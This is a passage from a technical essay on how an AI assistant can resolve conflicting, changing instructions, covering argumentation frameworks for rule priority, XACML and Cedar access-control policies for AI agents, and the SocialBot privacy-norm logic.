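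An automated suite checked the seven postulates in 49 scenarios, including rapid successive revisions and long chains of dependent entries, and Kumiho passed all of them. This is evidence that the program follows its specification. The other tests measured memory for conversations. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, Kumiho scored 0.447 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, and it declined to answer 97.5% of the questions designed to elicit invented information. On LoCoMo-Plus, where the agent has to recall an earlier constraint that the later question doesn't resemble, it scored 93.3%. The team that made LoCoMo-Plus got results in the mid-80s when they repeated the test, still far above the best published baseline of 45.7%.

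An assistant with years of instructions must recall a constraint at the right moment, and the LoCoMo-Plus result suggests that a versioned memory can help. Park attributes the high scores mainly to how the system indexes and selects memories, including an index of imagined future situations in which each memory might matter. The scores therefore provide little evidence about the revision postulates. To test the postulates, one could give an agent the instructions "French", "tables" and "not both" over several weeks, then check whether its next report follows the policy that the principal chose.

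## A dispute over which rule outranks which

The revision operators all gave priority to the newest instruction, but lawyers often argue that an older rule should prevail because it is narrower. Maranhão and colleagues give a Brazilian example in which these two criteria favor different rules. A new statute lets private companies that operate federal roads exploit the road margins commercially. An older rule gives electricity distributors the right to use the margins for their power lines. The rules conflict if the distributors' right means free use and commercial exploitation includes charging them a fee.

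Recency favours the statute, which lets the operator charge. Specificity seems to favour the older rule, which covers only electricity distributors, whereas the statute covers every kind of user. But someone could also call the statute narrower, because it covers only roads under concession, a limit the older rule lacks. According to Maranhão and colleagues, rank clearly prevails over both recency and specificity, but there may be no fixed criteria for choosing between those two.

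An assistant can face the same question. In January the principal says, "Email Mr Silva his figures every Friday at 7 pm," and in June, "Never email clients after 6 pm." The newer rule forbids the Friday email, but the older one is more specific and requires it.

### Arguments and attacks

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a general way to work out which arguments in a dispute a reasoner can accept. Dung's abstract argumentation framework is a graph in which each node is an argument and each arrow is an attack by one argument on another. The framework uses only the pattern of attacks and ignores the content of the arguments.

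- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks another member.
- A set *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
- A *complete extension* is a conflict-free set that contains exactly the arguments it defends.
- The *grounded extension* is the smallest complete extension. There is always exactly one.
- A *preferred extension* is a complete extension that no larger one contains. There may be several.

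To find the grounded extension of a finite graph, we start with the arguments that nothing attacks, add every argument they defend, and repeat until nothing changes. The legal theorist Giovanni Sartor gives an example using simplified rules from the Italian civil code. The first argument is that John is liable because he deliberately smashed Tom's car. The second is that he is not liable because he lacked mental capacity at the time. The third is that the exception for incapacity does not apply because he caused his own incapacity by taking illegal drugs. Nothing attacks the third argument, and it attacks the second. It therefore defends the first, and John has to pay.

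If two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either, the grounded extension contains neither, and there are two preferred extensions, each containing one of them. The grounded extension is therefore very cautious. Under it, the two notes about sending the contract by courier or by email give the assistant no reason to send the contract at all.

### Priorities that someone can dispute

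Dung's graph contains no priorities. A user can supply a ranking in advance that cancels some of the attacks, but then nobody can question the ranking within the system. In the 1990s Prakken and Sartor developed a logic that treats a priority as the conclusion of an argument. The claim "the statute prevails because it is later" then has premises, and an opponent can attack it like any other argument.

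Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, gives the example of a newspaper that wants to report a cabinet minister's illness. One speaker cites the principle that nobody may publish private information against a person's will, and the other cites the principle that newspapers may publish anything of public significance. The first speaker replies that the illness is unlikely to affect the minister's work, and that in such cases the privacy principle has priority. A fixed ranking of the two principles could not express this, because the priority depends on whether the illness is likely to affect the minister's work.

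*Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks* (Modgil, 2009) lets an argument about priority attack another attack, so an arrow in the graph can point at another arrow. Sartor's version labels both arguments and attacks IN or OUT. An argument or attack is OUT if an argument that is IN defeats it through an attack that is IN. Otherwise, it is IN.

### Working out the road dispute

The dispute begins with four arguments.

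| Argument | Claim | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | The statute lets the operator charge. | B |
| B | The older rule makes the margins free for distributors. | A |
| C | The statute prevails because it is later. | D, and B's attack on A |
| D | The older rule prevails because it is narrower. | C, and A's attack on B |

Without any further rule, C and D attack each other and the grounded extension is empty. If C is IN, then D is OUT, B's attack on A fails, and A's attack on B succeeds, which gives the preferred extension {A, C}. If D is IN instead, the same reasoning gives {B, D}. The operator is permitted to charge in one extension but not in the other.

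Now add argument E, a rule that ranks specificity above recency. It attacks C's attack on D.

1. Nothing attacks E, so E is IN and C's attack on D is OUT.
2. Nothing now defeats D, so D is IN and C is OUT.
3. D defeats A's attack on B. B's attack on A stands, because C is OUT.
4. B is IN and A is OUT, so the operator may not charge.

The operator can reply with argument F, that the statute is narrower because it covers only roads under concession, and therefore prevails. D and F attack each other because each rests on a different rule being the narrower one. E does not resolve the conflict, since both arguments rely on specificity, so the question is open again.

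A definition could end that disagreement. Let G be the rule that one norm is narrower than another only if the second covers every case the first covers, and others too. Distributors also use roads without a concession, and other businesses use roads with one, so neither norm is narrower. G attacks both D and F, which leaves recency as the only ground of priority, so the operator may charge after all.

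| Arguments in the graph | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions | May the operator charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to D | none of them | {A, C} and {B, D} | undecided |
| A to E | {B, D, E} | {B, D, E} | no |
| A to F | {E} | {B, D, E} and {A, C, E, F} | undecided |
| A to G | {A, C, E, G} | {A, C, E, G} | yes |

Every extension from the second row on contains the rule ranking specificity above recency, yet the answer changes twice after it is added. A principal who tells an assistant "narrower rules beat newer ones" may therefore not have settled which rule wins. In Mr Silva's case the instruction is enough, because his Friday email is one of the evening emails that the June rule forbids.

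### Weakest and last links

Each side of the road dispute relied on one rule, but many arguments chain several rules, and a ranking of rules doesn't directly show which chain is stronger. In ASPIC+, a widely used framework for arguments with internal structure, an argument is a tree of premises and inference rules. Some rules are strict and allow no exceptions, while others are defeasible. An opponent can attack a premise, a conclusion or the use of a defeasible rule.

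Priority affects only some of these attacks. An attack on a conclusion normally fails if the attacking argument is weaker than the part it attacks, but an attack on the use of a rule succeeds whatever the ranking. If the principal says, "The instruction about Mr Silva doesn't apply in August," the assistant cannot justify emailing him in August by arguing that the instruction ranks higher.

*Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025) names the weakest-link and last-link principles as two of the most popular ways to rank whole arguments. Under the weakest-link principle, the ranking depends on all the defeasible rules and disputable premises in an argument, while under the last-link principle it depends mainly on the defeasible rules nearest the conclusion. In O'Reilly's case, the argument for opening the window uses the captain's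 and the colonel's orders, and the argument for keeping it shut uses only the major's. The last-link principle therefore favors opening the window, as Reduction does, while the weakest-link principle favors keeping it shut, as Greedy does.

Neither principle gives Optimization's answer, in which O'Reilly drops the captain's order. To reproduce it, Liao and colleagues add a defeat against every argument that uses an order outside the set he can obey when orders are taken from the highest rank down. This removes the arguments for the heating and the open window. An earlier version of their work added permissions instead, but this did not guarantee that every such argument fails.

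"Weakest link" is also ambiguous. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) distinguishes two ways to compare sets of rules. In the elitist comparison, a set is weaker if one of its rules ranks below every rule in the other set. The argument for opening the window is then weaker, because the captain's order ranks below the major's. In the democratic comparison, a set is weaker if each of its rules ranks below some rule in the other set. The argument for keeping the window shut is then weaker, because the major's order ranks below the colonel's, and O'Reilly opens the window. Two programmers working from a specification that says only to use the weakest link could therefore build assistants that do opposite things.

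Sartor uses the last-link principle for legal arguments. It compares arguments by the authority of the last rule applied and ignores how doubtful the earlier steps were. Suppose the assistant guesses from a signature that a message comes from the principal's lawyer, and a high-ranking rule requires sending the lawyer whatever files she requests. Under the last-link principle, the argument for sending the files defeats an argument from a middle-ranking rule against releasing files to unverified senders, however weak the guess about the signature. The elitist weakest-link principle would prevent the release if the rule for guessing identities from signatures ranks low.

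### Changing the ranking and leaving the rules alone

A principal may accept every rule and still dislike what the rules produce together. In *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) study revisions that change only how the rules are ranked. They compare this to the work of a lawyer, who usually cannot change the law or the facts but can argue about which norm prevails.

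In one example, a couple who both have cystic fibrosis want medically assisted reproduction so that their children will be healthy. An Italian act allows it only in cases of sterility, and the couple are not sterile. Standard medical practice in 15 EU countries would allow it. An Italian judge ranks the act above the medical practice because the practice is not a proper legal rule. The European Court of Human Rights uses the same rules and facts but reverses this one priority, on grounds of both rank and specificity, and so reaches the opposite result.

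Governatori and colleagues show that a new ranking of rules can stop a conclusion from following, replace it with its opposite, or establish a new conclusion. They relate these three changes to AGM contraction, revision and expansion, and find that only some of the AGM postulates hold.

Reordering rules cannot establish a conclusion that no chain of rules leads to. For example, if the principal had never asked for Mr Silva's figures to be sent, no ranking could create a duty to send them. Reordering also cannot remove a conclusion if no rule could oppose any step of the argument for it.

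Deciding whether a suitable ranking exists is NP-complete. Checking a proposed ranking is quick, because the time needed to compute a theory's conclusions grows in proportion to its size. Finding one may require searching through a huge number of rankings, and no known method is fast in every case. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula made of three-part clauses. It translates each formula into a set of rules so that some ranking blocks a particular conclusion exactly when the formula has a solution. This is a worst-case result, and a rule base with few conflicts may cause no difficulty.

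Where several rankings give the desired result, they may respond differently to later changes. Suppose rules 1 and 2 each tell the assistant to send a newsletter, and rules 3 and 4 each tell it not to. Rule 1 outranks rule 3 and rule 2 outranks rule 4, so the assistant sends it. In defeasible logic the rules on one side can win as a team, with each defeating a different opponent. The principal now wants the newsletter stopped and can re-rank the rules in two ways:

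- Put rule 4 above both rule 1 and rule 2, and leave rule 1 above rule 3.
- Put rule 3 above rule 1, and rule 4 above rule 2.

If a later rule defeats rule 4, the principal who relied only on rule 4 has to rebuild the ranking around rule 3, while the principal who reversed both priorities only has to add that rule 3 outranks rule 2.

The principal will object to a result more often than propose a ranking. If the assistant skips Mr Silva's email and the principal complains, the assistant could rank the January instruction above the June ban, or it could rank specificity above recency in general. The second change would also affect every other conflict between an old narrow rule and a new broad one. *Preference Elicitation in Assumption-Based Argumentation* presents an algorithm for a related problem. Given a set of desired conclusions, the algorithm lists every set of preferences among a system's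 assumptions that would produce them. With such a list, an assistant could show the principal which other conflicts each possible correction would affect.

### Who supplies the last priority

The main benefit of arguing about priorities is that the principal can see and contest each step. *Prioritised Default Logic as Argumentation with Partial Order Default Priorities* (2016) similarly argues for translating default logic into arguments so that people can inspect the reasoning and take part in it. An assistant that emails Mr Silva at 7 pm can report that it treated his instruction as narrower than the ban and ranked narrower rules above newer ones. The principal may accept the classification and reject the ranking, or the reverse. A list of priorities alone would not show which of the two to correct.

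But people can also dispute the argument for a ranking, and settling that dispute may require another ranking. Someone could attack E by arguing that specificity outranks recency only in tax law, and someone else could ask why that restriction should prevail. Even a settled order of principles doesn't prevent such disputes. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, the Italian army rejects an application from an immigrant with an Italian parent on the ground that a constitutional article outranks an ordinary law. His lawyer replies that the ordinary law prevails because it deals specifically with foreigners who join the army to obtain citizenship.

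Modgil and Prakken, in *Reasoning about Preferences in Structured Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, stop the regress by arranging arguments in a finite number of levels. Only arguments one level up can attack the attacks at a given level, and nothing can attack the attacks at the top. In the road dispute, A and B are at the bottom, C, D and F are above them, and E is at the top. If an opponent added a rule ranking recency above specificity, it would join E at the top, and the two would remain deadlocked. *Argumentation with justified preferences* instead builds a sequence of frameworks, each justifying the preferences used in the next, and starts from criteria that apply without justification. In both designs, somebody must supply a top level or starting point that is not open to challenge within the system. For an assistant with one principal, the principal should supply it.

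The assistant may not know what the principal would choose. Yuste-Ginel (2026), in *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks*, studies ASPIC+ when one agent is unsure how another ranks the arguments. The method considers every way of filling in the missing preferences. Two arguments with contradictory conclusions have three possible graphs: the first defeats the second, the second defeats the first, or each defeats the other. A model that treats each defeat as independently uncertain would add a fourth graph, in which neither argument defeats the other, but no ranking can produce it. The paper covers unknown preferences and not the arguments for them, but an assistant could use the same method to decide when to consult the principal. If every possible ranking leads to the same instruction about Mr Silva's email, the assistant can act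 without asking.

Other people can also argue about priority. Mr Silva might write, "My standing request is more specific than your office policy, so it comes first." He may be right that his request is more specific. A specification would have to state whether the assistant may add a client's arguments to the graph or only the principal's.

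## Permit and deny rules in access control, from XACML to AI agents

When an argument over priority ends in deadlock, the assistant has to wait for someone to settle it. A program that controls access to files or payments usually has to allow or refuse each request at once. Designers of access control systems therefore choose a combining algorithm in advance, a fixed procedure that turns the results of several matching rules into one decision. If they have decided, for example, that any ban overrides any permission, it doesn't matter whether Mr Silva's request is more specific than the evening ban.

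### One request under four combining algorithms

The standards body OASIS maintains a language for such rules called XACML. In OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0* (2013), each rule has an effect, either permit or deny, and may have a target and a condition that limit the requests it applies to. Suppose the principal has written three rules, in this order:

- *General permission:* permit emails to clients.
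- *Evening ban:* deny emails to clients after 6 pm.
- *Dispute ban:* deny emails to clients who are in a legal dispute with the firm.

The assistant asks to email Mr Silva at 7 pm, while the disputes database is down. The general permission gives Permit and the evening ban gives Deny. The dispute ban gives Indeterminate, which means that an error prevented the system from evaluating the rule. At 3 pm the evening ban would give NotApplicable, because the system would evaluate its condition and find it false.

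| Combining algorithm | Email at 7 pm | Email at 3 pm | Deleting the client list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Indeterminate | NotApplicable |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | NotApplicable |
| First-applicable | Permit | Permit | NotApplicable |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Deny |

Deny-overrides returns Indeterminate at 3 pm because the dispute ban might have produced a Deny, which would have outweighed the permission. To work this out, the algorithm tracks which effect a failed rule could have had. If the failed rule had been a second permission, the result would have been Permit despite the error.

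The first-applicable algorithm checks the rules in order and stops at the first one that applies. If the evening ban comes first, the email at 7 pm gets a Deny. If the dispute ban comes first, evaluation stops at the error and the result is Indeterminate at either hour.

No rule mentions deleting the client list, so three of the algorithms return NotApplicable and leave the next step to the program that sent the request. Deny-unless-permit always returns Permit or Deny, which is why OASIS recommends it for the top level of a set of policies. The opposite algorithm, permit-unless-deny, would let the assistant delete the list because no rule forbids it.

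A missing record can have a different effect from a broken database. If the database works but has no entry for Mr Silva, XACML by default treats the missing value as an empty collection. A test for "in dispute" is then false, so the dispute ban doesn't apply. To get an error instead, the rule writer has to turn on the MustBePresent option.

None of the standard algorithms takes into account a rule's issue date or how narrow the rule is. One of them, only-one-applicable, combines whole policies and returns Indeterminate when more than one covers the request, so it reports a conflict without settling it. The standard also allows custom algorithms with parameters, so a firm could write one that takes dates and gives priority to the newest rule. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor that no longer depends on XML, keeps the same family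 of algorithms.

### Rule order in firewalls

Firewalls commonly use first-applicable, usually under the name "first match". The firewall compares each packet of data with its rules from the top of the list and follows the first one that fits. Suppose a company's web server is part of its office network and the list reads:

1. Block all traffic from outside to the office network.
2. Allow web traffic from outside to the web server.

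The permission never takes effect because the block above it matches every packet the permission covers. Administrators call such a rule shadowed. Swapping the two lines fixes this by making the permission an exception to the block.

The company would probably notice this mistake within hours, when customers could not reach its website. The reverse mistake is harder to notice because nobody complains. If line 1 allows everything from a partner's network and line 2 blocks one infected machine there, the infected machine gets through. Several earlier rules can also combine to hide a later one. For example, a rule for mornings and a rule for afternoons together hide a rule for the whole day, so comparing rules two at a time doesn't find every hidden rule.

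Under first match, a principal could apply the usual grounds of priority by ordering the rules. Adding each new instruction at the top gives priority to the newest, and placing narrow rules above broad ones gives priority to the more specific. Adding new instructions at the bottom, as people do with most lists, gives priority to the oldest. But the list doesn't show why a rule is where it is. Someone who moves the evening ban can't tell from the list whether it was above the general permission because it was newer, because it was narrower, or by accident.

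### Cedar and the irrelevance of order

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, developed Cedar, an open-source language that avoids this problem. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) presents the language as an alternative to access checks scattered through a program's code, where a programmer can easily drop a "not" or nest conditions wrongly. The paper reports that such mistakes account for four of the top 25 security weaknesses of 2023.

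Each Cedar policy either permits or forbids some set of requests. The general permission and the evening ban could look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"EmailClient", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"EmailClient", resource)
when { context.hour >= 18 };
```

In Cedar, "principal" means whoever makes the request, which here is the assistant and not the person who instructs it. Let P₁ to Pₘ be the sets of requests that the permit policies match, and F₁ to Fₙ the sets that the forbid policies match. Cedar's decision procedure then amounts to one line of set theory:

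Allowed = (P₁ ∪ … ∪ Pₘ) − (F₁ ∪ … ∪ Fₙ)

If there are no policies, nothing is allowed, whereas in Lewis's game everything is permissible at the start. A request that matches both a permit and a forbid policy is denied. The order of the policies doesn't affect the result, because a union of sets is the same in any order.

Cedar denies the 7 pm email and the deletion of the client list. Its decision on the 3 pm email depends on how it treats errors. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that Cedar ignores a policy that produces an error. If the dispute ban produces an error because Mr Silva's record has no dispute field, Cedar allows the email, whereas deny-overrides returned Indeterminate. Ignoring a policy that produces an error is cautious when the policy is a permission, but not when it is a ban, because Cedar may then allow an action that the ban was meant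 to prevent.

Cedar includes a validator that checks policies against a description of the application's data and requires authors to test whether an optional field exists before using it. This prevents the error, but the email can still be sent when the dispute field is missing if the rule is "forbid if there is a dispute field and it is true". To block the email in that case, the author would have to write "forbid unless there is a dispute field and it is false".

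### Changes of mind under forbid-overrides

Suppose the evening ban is in place and the principal says, "You may email Mr Silva on Fridays at 7 pm." A new permit policy would enlarge the left-hand side of the formula, but Cedar still subtracts the evening ban, so the assistant still can't send the email. No later permission can undo an earlier prohibition. Somebody has to edit the ban:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"EmailClient", resource)
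when { context.hour >= 18 }
unless { resource == Client::"silva" &&
         context.day == "Friday" && context.hour == 19 };
```

The exception only stops the ban from applying. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states that an "unless" clause on a forbid policy doesn't grant permission, so the email also needs the general permission.

Whoever makes the change has to find every ban that covers the email, because any one of them is enough to block it. This is simpler than finding the sets of rules that jointly implied the ban on sending invoices to contractors, since Cedar policies don't refer to one another. But if a policy bars contractors from the group "confidential" and the application's records put invoices in that group, that person again has to choose between changing the rule and changing the classification.

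Forbid-overrides suits an organisation where many people write rules, because a security officer can forbid an act once and no colleague can allow it by accident. It suits a single principal less well, because people usually expect their later instruction to take effect. The assistant could edit the stored rules itself whenever the principal changes an instruction, but a ban would then offer little protection if the assistant misunderstood the principal. Products for AI agents generally require a person to make or approve each edit to the rules.

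The decision also depends only on the current policies. Once someone has edited the evening ban, Cedar can't determine whether an email sent last month was allowed unless the application supplies the old version.

### AI agents in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an AWS service for running AI agents. Its policy component, announced on March 3 in AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), places a gateway between an agent and its tools. When the agent proposes a call, such as a $450 refund on a particular order, the gateway turns it into a Cedar request containing the user's identity, the tool and its arguments. The gateway passes the call on only if the policies allow it. Other companies are adopting Cedar for the same purpose. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, explains that NVIDIA chose Cedar for its agent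 sandbox partly because a program can always determine how two Cedar policies compare.

Cedar decides each request without regard to earlier events, but many rules for agents concern sequences of actions, such as "get approval first" or "stay under a total". In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose temporal policies can refer to earlier events in a session, which is a series of calls that share an identifier. For example, AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a bank's agent that may transfer money only if it has verified the caller's identity for the same account within the previous 15 minutes.

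The engine records both the agent's requests and their outcomes, and a policy's author has to choose which to count. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an example from AWS with a cap of $5,000. An agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. A policy that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while one that adds up requests denies the third. But a policy that counts requests also counts denied ones. Under the bank's cap of $50,000 in 12 hours, a mistaken request for $60,000 would be denied and would then block every other transfer in that session for 12 hours.

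Temporal policies cover much less time than a principal's standing rules. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a condition can cover only events from the past 24 hours of the current session. The caller supplies the session's identifier, so starting a new session restarts any count. These policies could not determine whether Dana should hear about an April change to a contract signed in January.

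When someone adds or updates a temporal policy, AgentCore ends the open sessions that depend on such policies, and each new session starts with an empty history. AWS reasons that the recorded events make sense only under the rules in force when the session began. Governatori and Rotolo instead handled rule changes by keeping both versions of the rules. Discarding the history prevents inconsistent decisions, but a supervisor's approval from just before the change no longer counts, and transfers already made no longer count toward the cap.

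### Allowed acts and required acts

"Never email clients after 6 pm" translates easily into Cedar, but "Answer every client within an hour" does not. The principal can permit the assistant to answer but cannot require it to, because Cedar evaluates only requests, and an assistant that makes none complies with every set of policies. The conflict at 7 pm therefore does not appear in Cedar, which can represent only one of the two obligations.

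XACML uses the word "obligation" for an operation that the enforcing program must carry out along with a decision, such as writing a log entry. It arises only when someone makes a request. These obligations can vary from one run to the next, because deny-overrides may process rules in any order and can stop at the first Deny, before it reaches another rule with an obligation attached.

AWS lists "redact a Social Security number before storing the note" among the instructions that its tools can't translate, because the engine can only permit or deny a call. InfoQ reports that AWS plans to extend Dogwood to express what must eventually happen. The engine might then detect that a client had waited too long for an answer, but the assistant would still have to write it.

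### From a principal's sentence to a policy

AgentCore can draft policies from ordinary English. AWS describes four steps:

1. Split the document into rules that each concern particular tools.
2. Set aside the rules that the language can't express.
3. Translate the rest into Dogwood.
4. Check each draft for errors in syntax or names, and retry a limited number of times if there are any.

One of AWS's examples shows how a draft can pass these checks and still differ from the original sentence. The bank's rule begins "Do not initiate a transfer unless" and then gives the condition about verifying the caller. The tool translated it as a *permit* policy with that condition. Under default deny, this works as long as no other policy permits transfers. Suppose the bank later adds "Customers may move up to $100 between their own accounts." The new permit policy matches a $50 transfer by an unverified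 caller, so the engine allows it. The later permission undoes the earlier prohibition because the tool stored the prohibition as a permission. A forbid policy with an "unless" clause would still have blocked the transfer.

AWS's *Policy Overview* describes further checks that use automated reasoning to find drafts that are too permissive or too restrictive, and a mode that logs decisions without enforcing them. A newer service, AWS Greenlight, also helps with later changes. It flags conflicting rules and shows which recorded calls a proposed change would block, according to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026). It can also propose updates, based on an agent's recent activity, for people to review. Showing the blocked calls is a good way to consult a principal, who can judge a list of examples more easily than a formula. Updates based on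 activity need more care because they start from what the agent has done rather than what the principal has said.

### What the proofs about Cedar cover

Disselkoen and colleagues wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved several properties of it:

- A request that matches a forbid policy gets a denial.
- A request that matches no permit policy gets a denial.
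- The order of the policies and any duplicates make no difference.
- A policy that the validator accepts never produces a type error.
- Every evaluation comes to an end.

The proofs apply to the model, which had 1,673 lines in 2024. AWS runs a separate program of 15,693 lines, written in Rust. Every day, the team runs both on millions of random inputs and looks for different answers. The team found four bugs in the validator while working on the proofs, and 21 more in various parts of Cedar through testing. The model leaves out the parser, which reads the text of a policy, so the team can only test that part. Together, the proofs and tests are strong evidence that Cedar applies policies as designed, though weaker than a proof about the Rust program itself.

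Cedar can also compare two sets of policies. It translates them into logical formulas, and a solver searches for a request that one set allows and the other denies. Cutler and colleagues describe a to-do list application in which interns may not create lists. A policy author replaces a permit policy and a forbid policy with a single permit policy that excludes interns. The solver finds that the change unintentionally stops an intern named Aaron from viewing his own lists. Such queries took 75.1 milliseconds on average. A principal who edits the evening ban could use the same tool to check that the edit affects only Mr Silva's emails. Policies with temporal conditions can't be analysed this way, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language.

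The solver compares policies with each other, and no proof about Cedar shows that a policy matches what its author meant. In an example from AWS's documentation, refunds must be "limited to $500 or less", but the policy meant to enforce this contains the condition `context.input.amount < 500`, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. All the proved properties hold for this policy, and the validator would not catch the error, since `<` and `<=` both compare two numbers. Checking the policy against recorded calls would reveal the error only if one of them requested a refund of exactly $500.

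## SocialBot and one user's changing privacy rules

In Cedar, a ban overrides every permission, so a principal who wants an exception has to edit the ban. Most people would rather just state the exception. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, present a logic that lets a single user do this. In their example, Karli gives an AI agent three instructions as her life changes:

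1. "Do not share my medical records."
2. After her wedding: "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking."
3. After she has children: "You must share my health conditions with my children."

SocialBot, a program that people write to in Microsoft Teams, uses this logic. It never deletes or rewrites an instruction, so it keeps all three and works out what Karli currently permits whenever someone asks about her.

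### How SocialBot stores a rule

SocialBot translates each instruction into a record with four parts. The record for Karli's second instruction looks like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Context | someone is Karli's husband |
| Behaviour | SocialBot reveals one of Karli's prescriptions to that person |
| Verdict | optional (the alternatives are obligatory and impermissible) |
| Time | when Karli gave the instruction |

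The record refers to whoever is Karli's husband, so if she remarried, it would apply to her new husband without another instruction.

Olson and colleagues distinguish what a user has said from what the user believes. Karli said not to share her medical records. It is only an estimate that she doesn't want her mother to know her prescriptions, since she may not mind and may never have mentioned it. A later instruction can change the estimate without changing the record of what she said.

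Before SocialBot carries out a plan that would reveal something about Karli, it checks whether she permits the disclosure. Her rules can block a plan but can't make SocialBot start one, so the logic treats both "obligatory" and "optional" as permissions.

### Which rule prevails

Two rules with opposite verdicts can conflict in three ways when both of their contexts hold. The classification comes from Alf Ross.

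- *Direct conflict:* both rules cover the same acts, as with "do not share my medical records" and "you may share my medical records".
- *Indirect conflict:* one rule covers everything the other covers and more. Sharing medical records includes telling Karli's husband about her prescriptions.
- *Intersecting conflict:* the rules overlap, but each also covers acts that the other doesn't. "You may share my medical records" and "do not upset my husband" conflict only where sharing a record would upset him.

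The logic also needs an assumption about acts that Karli has never mentioned. *Prohibitive closure*, which SocialBot uses, treats them as forbidden, while *permissive closure* treats them as allowed. Olson and colleagues consider prohibitive closure more reasonable for sensitive information and permissive closure more reasonable for simple acts such as walking or sitting.

It therefore needs a permission from Karli that applies in the current context and covers the act. Even then, a prohibition that applies in the same context defeats the permission in either of two cases:

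1. Karli stated the prohibition later, and it covers every act that the permission covers.
2. The prohibition covers the act in question but not every act that the permission covers. Its date makes no difference.

A permission prevails over a prohibition only if it is newer and no broader than the prohibition. The paper's formal definition of "covers" reverses the two rules, so an implementer should follow the proofs instead. The paper states the results in four theorems.

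| Theorem | Karli's rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Do not share my medical records", and later "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking" | Her husband may learn her prescriptions. Everything else stays private. |
| 2 | "You must share my health conditions with my children", and later "Do not share my medical records" | Her children may no longer learn her health conditions. |
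| 3 | "You may share my medical records" and "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking", in either order | SocialBot may share her records, but may not tell her husband about her prescriptions. |
| 4 | "You may share my medical records" and "Do not upset my husband", in either order | SocialBot may share her records except when this would upset her husband. |

In the first dialogue, the permission remains in force because the ban is older and covers all of it. In the second, the ban also covers all of the permission but is newer, so case 1 applies. The last two results follow from case 2. When two rules conflict directly, the newer one takes precedence.

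Karli's original three instructions work like those in the first dialogue. Both permissions are newer and narrower than the ban, so each makes an exception to it, and her employer still learns nothing.

Under permissive closure, permissions and prohibitions switch roles, so a prohibition holds unless Karli later states a permission that is no broader than the prohibition. As worded, this exception doesn't require the permission to cover the act in question. A later permission to tell Karli's husband about her prescriptions would also lift the ban on sending her records to her employer. An implementer has to add the requirement that the permission cover the act.

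### Old bans under a new permission

A later broad prohibition erases an earlier narrow permission, but a later broad permission doesn't lift an earlier narrow prohibition. If Karli once told SocialBot not to discuss her prescriptions with her husband and now says, "You may share everything about me," the old ban still holds. To lift it, she has to give a permission no broader than the ban, such as "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking." To lift all such bans, she would have to remember each one.

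Old bans can also reappear. If Karli follows the ban about her husband with "Do not share my medical records" and then "You may share my medical records", the permission cancels the second ban but not the first.

The problem is worse because SocialBot has no way to abrogate (withdraw) a rule. Karli can end her husband's permission only by forbidding what she had allowed. If she later says "You may share my medical records", the ban still excludes him. The new permission would have included him if she had been able to abrogate the old one instead.

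The outcome can also depend on whether SocialBot stores a restriction as context or as part of the behaviour, because the logic compares the behaviours of two rules but not their contexts. Suppose Karli says, "Do not share my medical records during the court case," and later, while the case is still going on, "You may share my medical records." Karli has no reason to know how SocialBot stored the phrase "during the court case." If it stored the phrase as context, the two rules cover the same acts and the newer permission prevails. If it stored the phrase as part of the behaviour, the ban is narrower than the permission, so the ban prevails.

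The researchers' earlier system gave narrow bans the same advantage for a different reason. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, introduced the Defeasible Deontic Inheritance Calculus, in which obligations pass to more general acts and prohibitions to more specific ones. If you must help cook, you must cook, and if you must not cook, you must not cook vegetables. "Cooking is optional" then implies that cooking is not forbidden in general, but not that every kind of cooking is allowed. It doesn't conflict with a ban on cooking vegetables, so the ban still applies. The paper therefore calls the priority of narrower rules a "red herring". In SocialBot, however, a permission does extend to the specific acts under it. Otherwise "You may share my medical records" would not let it share any particular record. A broad permission therefore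 does conflict with a narrow ban, and the ban prevails only because the researchers gave it priority. The 2024 calculus also kept "must" distinct from "may" and made no assumption about acts that nobody had mentioned.

### Privacy and ordinary tasks

There is a good case for this choice in privacy, because an agent can usually share later what it withheld, but it can't take back a disclosure. People also tend to have a particular reason for a narrow ban, and may not be thinking of the ban when they say "share everything".

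The US medical privacy rule in the Federal Register (2000) was even more cautious. If a patient's consent to her doctor excluded genetic information, and she later signed a form allowing the doctor to send that information to a nursing home, the doctor had to follow the more restrictive document unless she resolved the conflict, either by signing a new consent or in a conversation that the doctor documented. SocialBot would treat the later, narrower permission as an exception and share the information without asking. The government dropped the consent requirement behind this provision in 2002 (Holland & Knight, 2002).

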